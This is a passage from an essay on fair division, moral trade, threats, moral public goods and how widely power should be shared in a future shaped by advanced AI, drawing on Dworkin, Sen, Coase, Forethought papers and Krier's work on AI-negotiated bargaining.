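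The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the neighbors' wishes would be undercounting. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees that calling it "double counting" to include those wishes assumes what Dworkin needed to prove, since the label is fair only if we have already decided not to count them. Chang finds a better reason for ignoring some preferences in their content. A racist's wish that others should have less denies them the equal concern that was the reason for counting everyone's preferences. That is a good reason to ignore the racist's wish, but it doesn't apply to Nell.

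Nell's case is closer to Charles's. Her hopes for the river don't entitle her to extra money, but she can spend her own share on protecting it and try to make a deal with Omar.

### Deals about other people's lives

Sen gave an example of such a deal in 1970. A prude and a libertine have one copy of a novel that the prude finds indecent. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides only about their own reading, the prude declines and the libertine reads the book, though both would prefer that the prude read it. Sen concluded that liberal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang answers that people should be free to trade their rights, so that the prude can agree to read the book if the libertine agrees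 not to.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, apply the same idea to the long-run future. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they describe a person who starts recycling in exchange for a neighbor's promise to stop littering, so that both think the world has improved. They ask whether trades like this could make the future very good according to the correct moral view, rather than whether people's shares are fair. But the trades also matter for fairness, since they could give people with opposed conceptions of the good much more of what each wants.

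Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade will be necessary because people probably won't come to agree. Today almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, which help with most aims. Once people have plenty of these, they will turn to the aims themselves. Aims that lead to similar choices now may lead to very different ones when people can pursue them much further. For example, a life designed for as much pleasure as possible may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. If this is right, a list like Rawls's primary goods will become less useful for comparing shares as societies grow richer.

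### Aims that fit together and aims that compete

Different aims are sometimes compatible. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a pleasant and recognizably human society, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the first group had the Milky Way and the second had every other galaxy within reach, both would get nearly everything they want.

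The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes an arrangement in which resources near Earth go to everyday aims and distant ones go to more exotic aims, and suggests that people with either kind of aim could get about 99% of what they want. For example, two people might share 2 nearby star systems and 98 distant ones. The first cares only about the nearby systems, while the second values all 100 equally. An even split gives each person 1 nearby system and 49 distant ones, which is half of what each wants. If the first person then trades their 49 distant systems for the second person's nearby one, the first has 100% of what they want and the second has 98%.

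If both people want every system, and each thinks the other's plans for them are worthless, no trade can leave both better off than an even split. Having similar values doesn't always help. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

People with different values can sometimes share a compromise good. If one person cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that between two equal parties who always want more, even a perfect compromise only doubles what each would get alone. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that is nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

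The success of such bargains depends a lot on whether people's wants have a limit. A good weekend party takes limited resources, but people might also want to own more galaxies than a rival or make endless copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rich people to spend most of their wealth on whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, which may not be generous ones. Some goods also can't be divided. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals, mentions two groups that claim the same holy site. The standard answer is a lottery, but the survey finds little detail on how to set one up or enforce the result.

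### Conditions and threats

Trade on this scale would require people to find partners, agree on terms and keep their promises. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents negotiating for people will greatly reduce these transaction costs, and Obadia (2026) hopes for something similar in a program thesis for the British research agency ARIA. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that superintelligent systems might make contracts impossible to break. They also want power to be spread widely, since a small ruling group might include nobody with the right values. Majority rule could also cause problems if most people voted to ban something they cared little about but a minority valued highly.

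Threats are harder to deal with. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless a neighbor who cares about them hands over resources. Whether or not the neighbor complies, the neighbor would rather the person making the threat had never existed.

A threat can benefit the person who makes it even if nobody carries it out. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide 100 units, and neither gets anything without a deal. If they share the gains from agreement equally, each gets 50. One of them then commits to doing something, if the talks fail, that the other considers as bad as losing 40 units. The other person now gains more from any agreement, so equal gains require a split of 70 to 30. Both gain 70 compared with no deal, but the one who made the threat has taken 20 units from the other.

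Threats work best against people who care deeply about others, and people with strong scruples may refuse to make them. A threat that is carried out could do enormous damage, because some harms take few resources to produce and, on many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice. They say they haven't studied the problem closely, and they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Refusing to enforce any deal about other people's lives would remove some opportunities for extortion, but it would also rule out the agreement about recycling and litter.

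### A project that 100 people value a little

People can also gain from a deal when they all want the same thing but none of them wants it enough to pay for it alone. Imagine 100 people with one unit of money each. A unit spent privately is worth 1 to its owner. A unit that anyone gives to restoring a distant forest is worth 0.05 to every one of the 100. If person *i* keeps *x* and the group gives *G* in total, person *i* values the result at

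$$x_i+0.05\,G.$$

Suppose 100 people each have one unit of resources, and each unit given to a shared project is worth 0.05 to every one of them. Someone who gives alone loses 1 and gains 0.05, so nobody gives, and each person ends up with 1. If all 100 give, each loses 1 and gains 100 × 0.05 = 5. Everyone is better off as long as more than 1/0.05 = 20 people give. Forethought calls projects like this moral public goods, because people value them for moral reasons and benefit from them whether or not they contributed.

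That last feature makes a voluntary deal difficult. If the other 99 people give, the last person gets 5 by giving and 1 + 4.95 = 5.95 by refusing. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, since a refusal would cancel the project, but it also lets one stubborn or confused person ruin it for the rest. If 90 signatures are enough, the contract can take effect despite up to 10 refusals, but anyone who expects 90 others to sign will do better by refusing.

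Forethought modeled contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who each value a unit contributed to the project at 0.01, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value it at 0.00001, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would pay 1 and receive a benefit worth 900. Advanced technology could make this worse, because people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the project so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

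Forethought therefore favors taxation. A tax of one unit on everyone would fund the forest and leave each person with 5. But if 40 of the 100 people don't care about the forest, the tax leaves each of the other 60 better off by 4 and each of the 40 worse off by 1. The 60 could outvote the 40, who would have no complaint under either no-envy or undominated diversity. The 60 would still gain by paying for a smaller project themselves, since each would get 60 × 0.05 = 3 for one unit. But if the government taxed only people who said they cared, everyone would have a reason to say they didn't, just as Cai had a reason to lie about the trait.

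Smaller groups may also prefer their own projects. If ten of the 100 people speak a dying dialect and each values every unit spent on saving it at 0.6, they can give their ten units to the dialect and each get 6 from it, plus 4.5 from the other 90 people's contributions to the forest. Each of the 90 then gets 4.5 instead of 5.

Forethought's conclusions also depend on how much more people would give if offered a better bargain. Some people give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. They wouldn't give more even under a deal in which 99 others matched every dollar.

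### How many people should hold power?

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought asks how many people should share power over the long-run future. In one of its models, if people valued the forest at one-millionth of their private spending, it would take a million of them to make the deal worthwhile. Forethought guesses that people value shared projects at anywhere from one-millionth as much as their private spending to just as much, with every tenfold step equally likely. On that guess, each tenfold increase in the number of people with power adds about the same benefit, up to about a million people.

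A second model concerns rare people the essay calls bodhisattvas, who would use nearly everything they own to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals want the same distant resources for a purpose that doesn't fit with this. Most people are easygoers, who want a good life near Earth and let distant galaxies go cheaply. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If each of *N* people with power has a chance *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, the bodhisattvas' expected share is

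$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right].$$

The essay's example sets both chances at 1 in 10,000. It also considers destroyers, any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. If 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer, which is within the range the essay guesses, the results are:

| People with power | Expected share without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
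| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | close to 0% |

At first, adding people makes it more likely that the group includes a bodhisattva. Later additions mostly increase the risk of including a destroyer. The essay considers it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and gives this risk less weight. It also warns that diversity can make conflict more likely and coordination harder.

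Another benefit of sharing power is better thinking. A lone ruler may hear only from flatterers, human or artificial, while even ten or a hundred equals could challenge one another. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who explores rare values and finds an insight the others would accept. The essay expects this benefit to level off at about 10,000 people.

Taken together, the models suggest that the best number of people with power is between 10,000 and a million. The essay's best guess is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people likely to seize it. The numbers are very uncertain. For example, the essay estimates that between 1 person in 4 and 1 in a million is a bodhisattva. The models also assume that people with power differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, but the members of a small group that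 staged a coup would probably be much more alike.

These models aren't neutral tests of fair division. The second scores the future by how much the bodhisattvas control, and the essay treats whatever moral system its author would endorse on reflection as correct. A world in which a million people held all the power could score as well as one in which eight billion shared it, although nearly everyone left out would prefer to be one of the million. The essay makes a strong case against rule by a handful of people but a much weaker one for giving everybody a share.

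### What people bring to the table

A voluntary deal makes everyone who joins it better off by their own judgment, but it can't correct an unfair starting point. If one of the 100 people owns all 100 units, that person gives nothing to the forest, because they value a unit spent on it at 0.05 and a unit spent privately at 1. The other 99 want the forest restored but have nothing to offer in return.

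Ada has the same problem. After an equal split, the four people have only money to exchange, so Ada can't bargain for a better position, even though everyone prefers Cai's.

Starting shares include legal rights as well as money. Say the dam is worth 6 to Omar, and Nell would pay at most 4 to stop it. If Omar has the right to build, Nell can't offer enough, so he builds the dam and she gets nothing. If Nell has the right to a wild river and would give it up for 5, Omar still builds the dam but pays Nell between 5 and 6. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can reach efficient deals like this if the costs of bargaining are low. But Nell is much better off in the second case. If she wouldn't give up the river for less than 8, who starts with the right also determines whether the dam gets built.

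In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes AI agents will negotiate millions of deals over noise, traffic and pollution. He accepts that deciding who starts with which rights is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". A poor farmer who needs cash now might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democracies change them. He also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power so that poor people have capable agents too. He would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money.

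This kind of allowance would help Nell find out what Omar is willing to pay, but even a skilled negotiator can do little for someone with nothing to sell. Krier's idea that agents could unite 10,000 residents against a polluter is more promising, provided the law gives the residents a right to refuse. Bargaining from existing rights is harder to defend when the dispute is about AI's gains, because those rights include ownership of the inherited fortunes and company shares that people are arguing about.

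Another reply is that unequal shares matter less when some people are easy to satisfy. *Stratified Utopia* defends giving 99% of the cosmos to exotic aims on the ground that each side still gets 99% of what it wants, though it also finds something troubling in one set of values taking almost all the stars. No-envy partly supports this defense, because people who want nothing beyond the Milky Way don't envy the owners of other galaxies. But they might want more after further thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly warn that the timing of a bargain can change its result, because people who are still fairly poor may be content with goods that satisfy them quickly, but once they are rich their remaining wants may have no limit.

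Bargaining works better after a society has divided resources fairly. The essay on moral public goods recommends something close to this, with power spread widely and a government able to tax people for shared projects. Equal claims to distant resources would give everyone something to trade, but a shrewd negotiator could still get better terms than a timid one, which can't happen in Dworkin's auction. Ada's poorer health would also still call for separate compensation.
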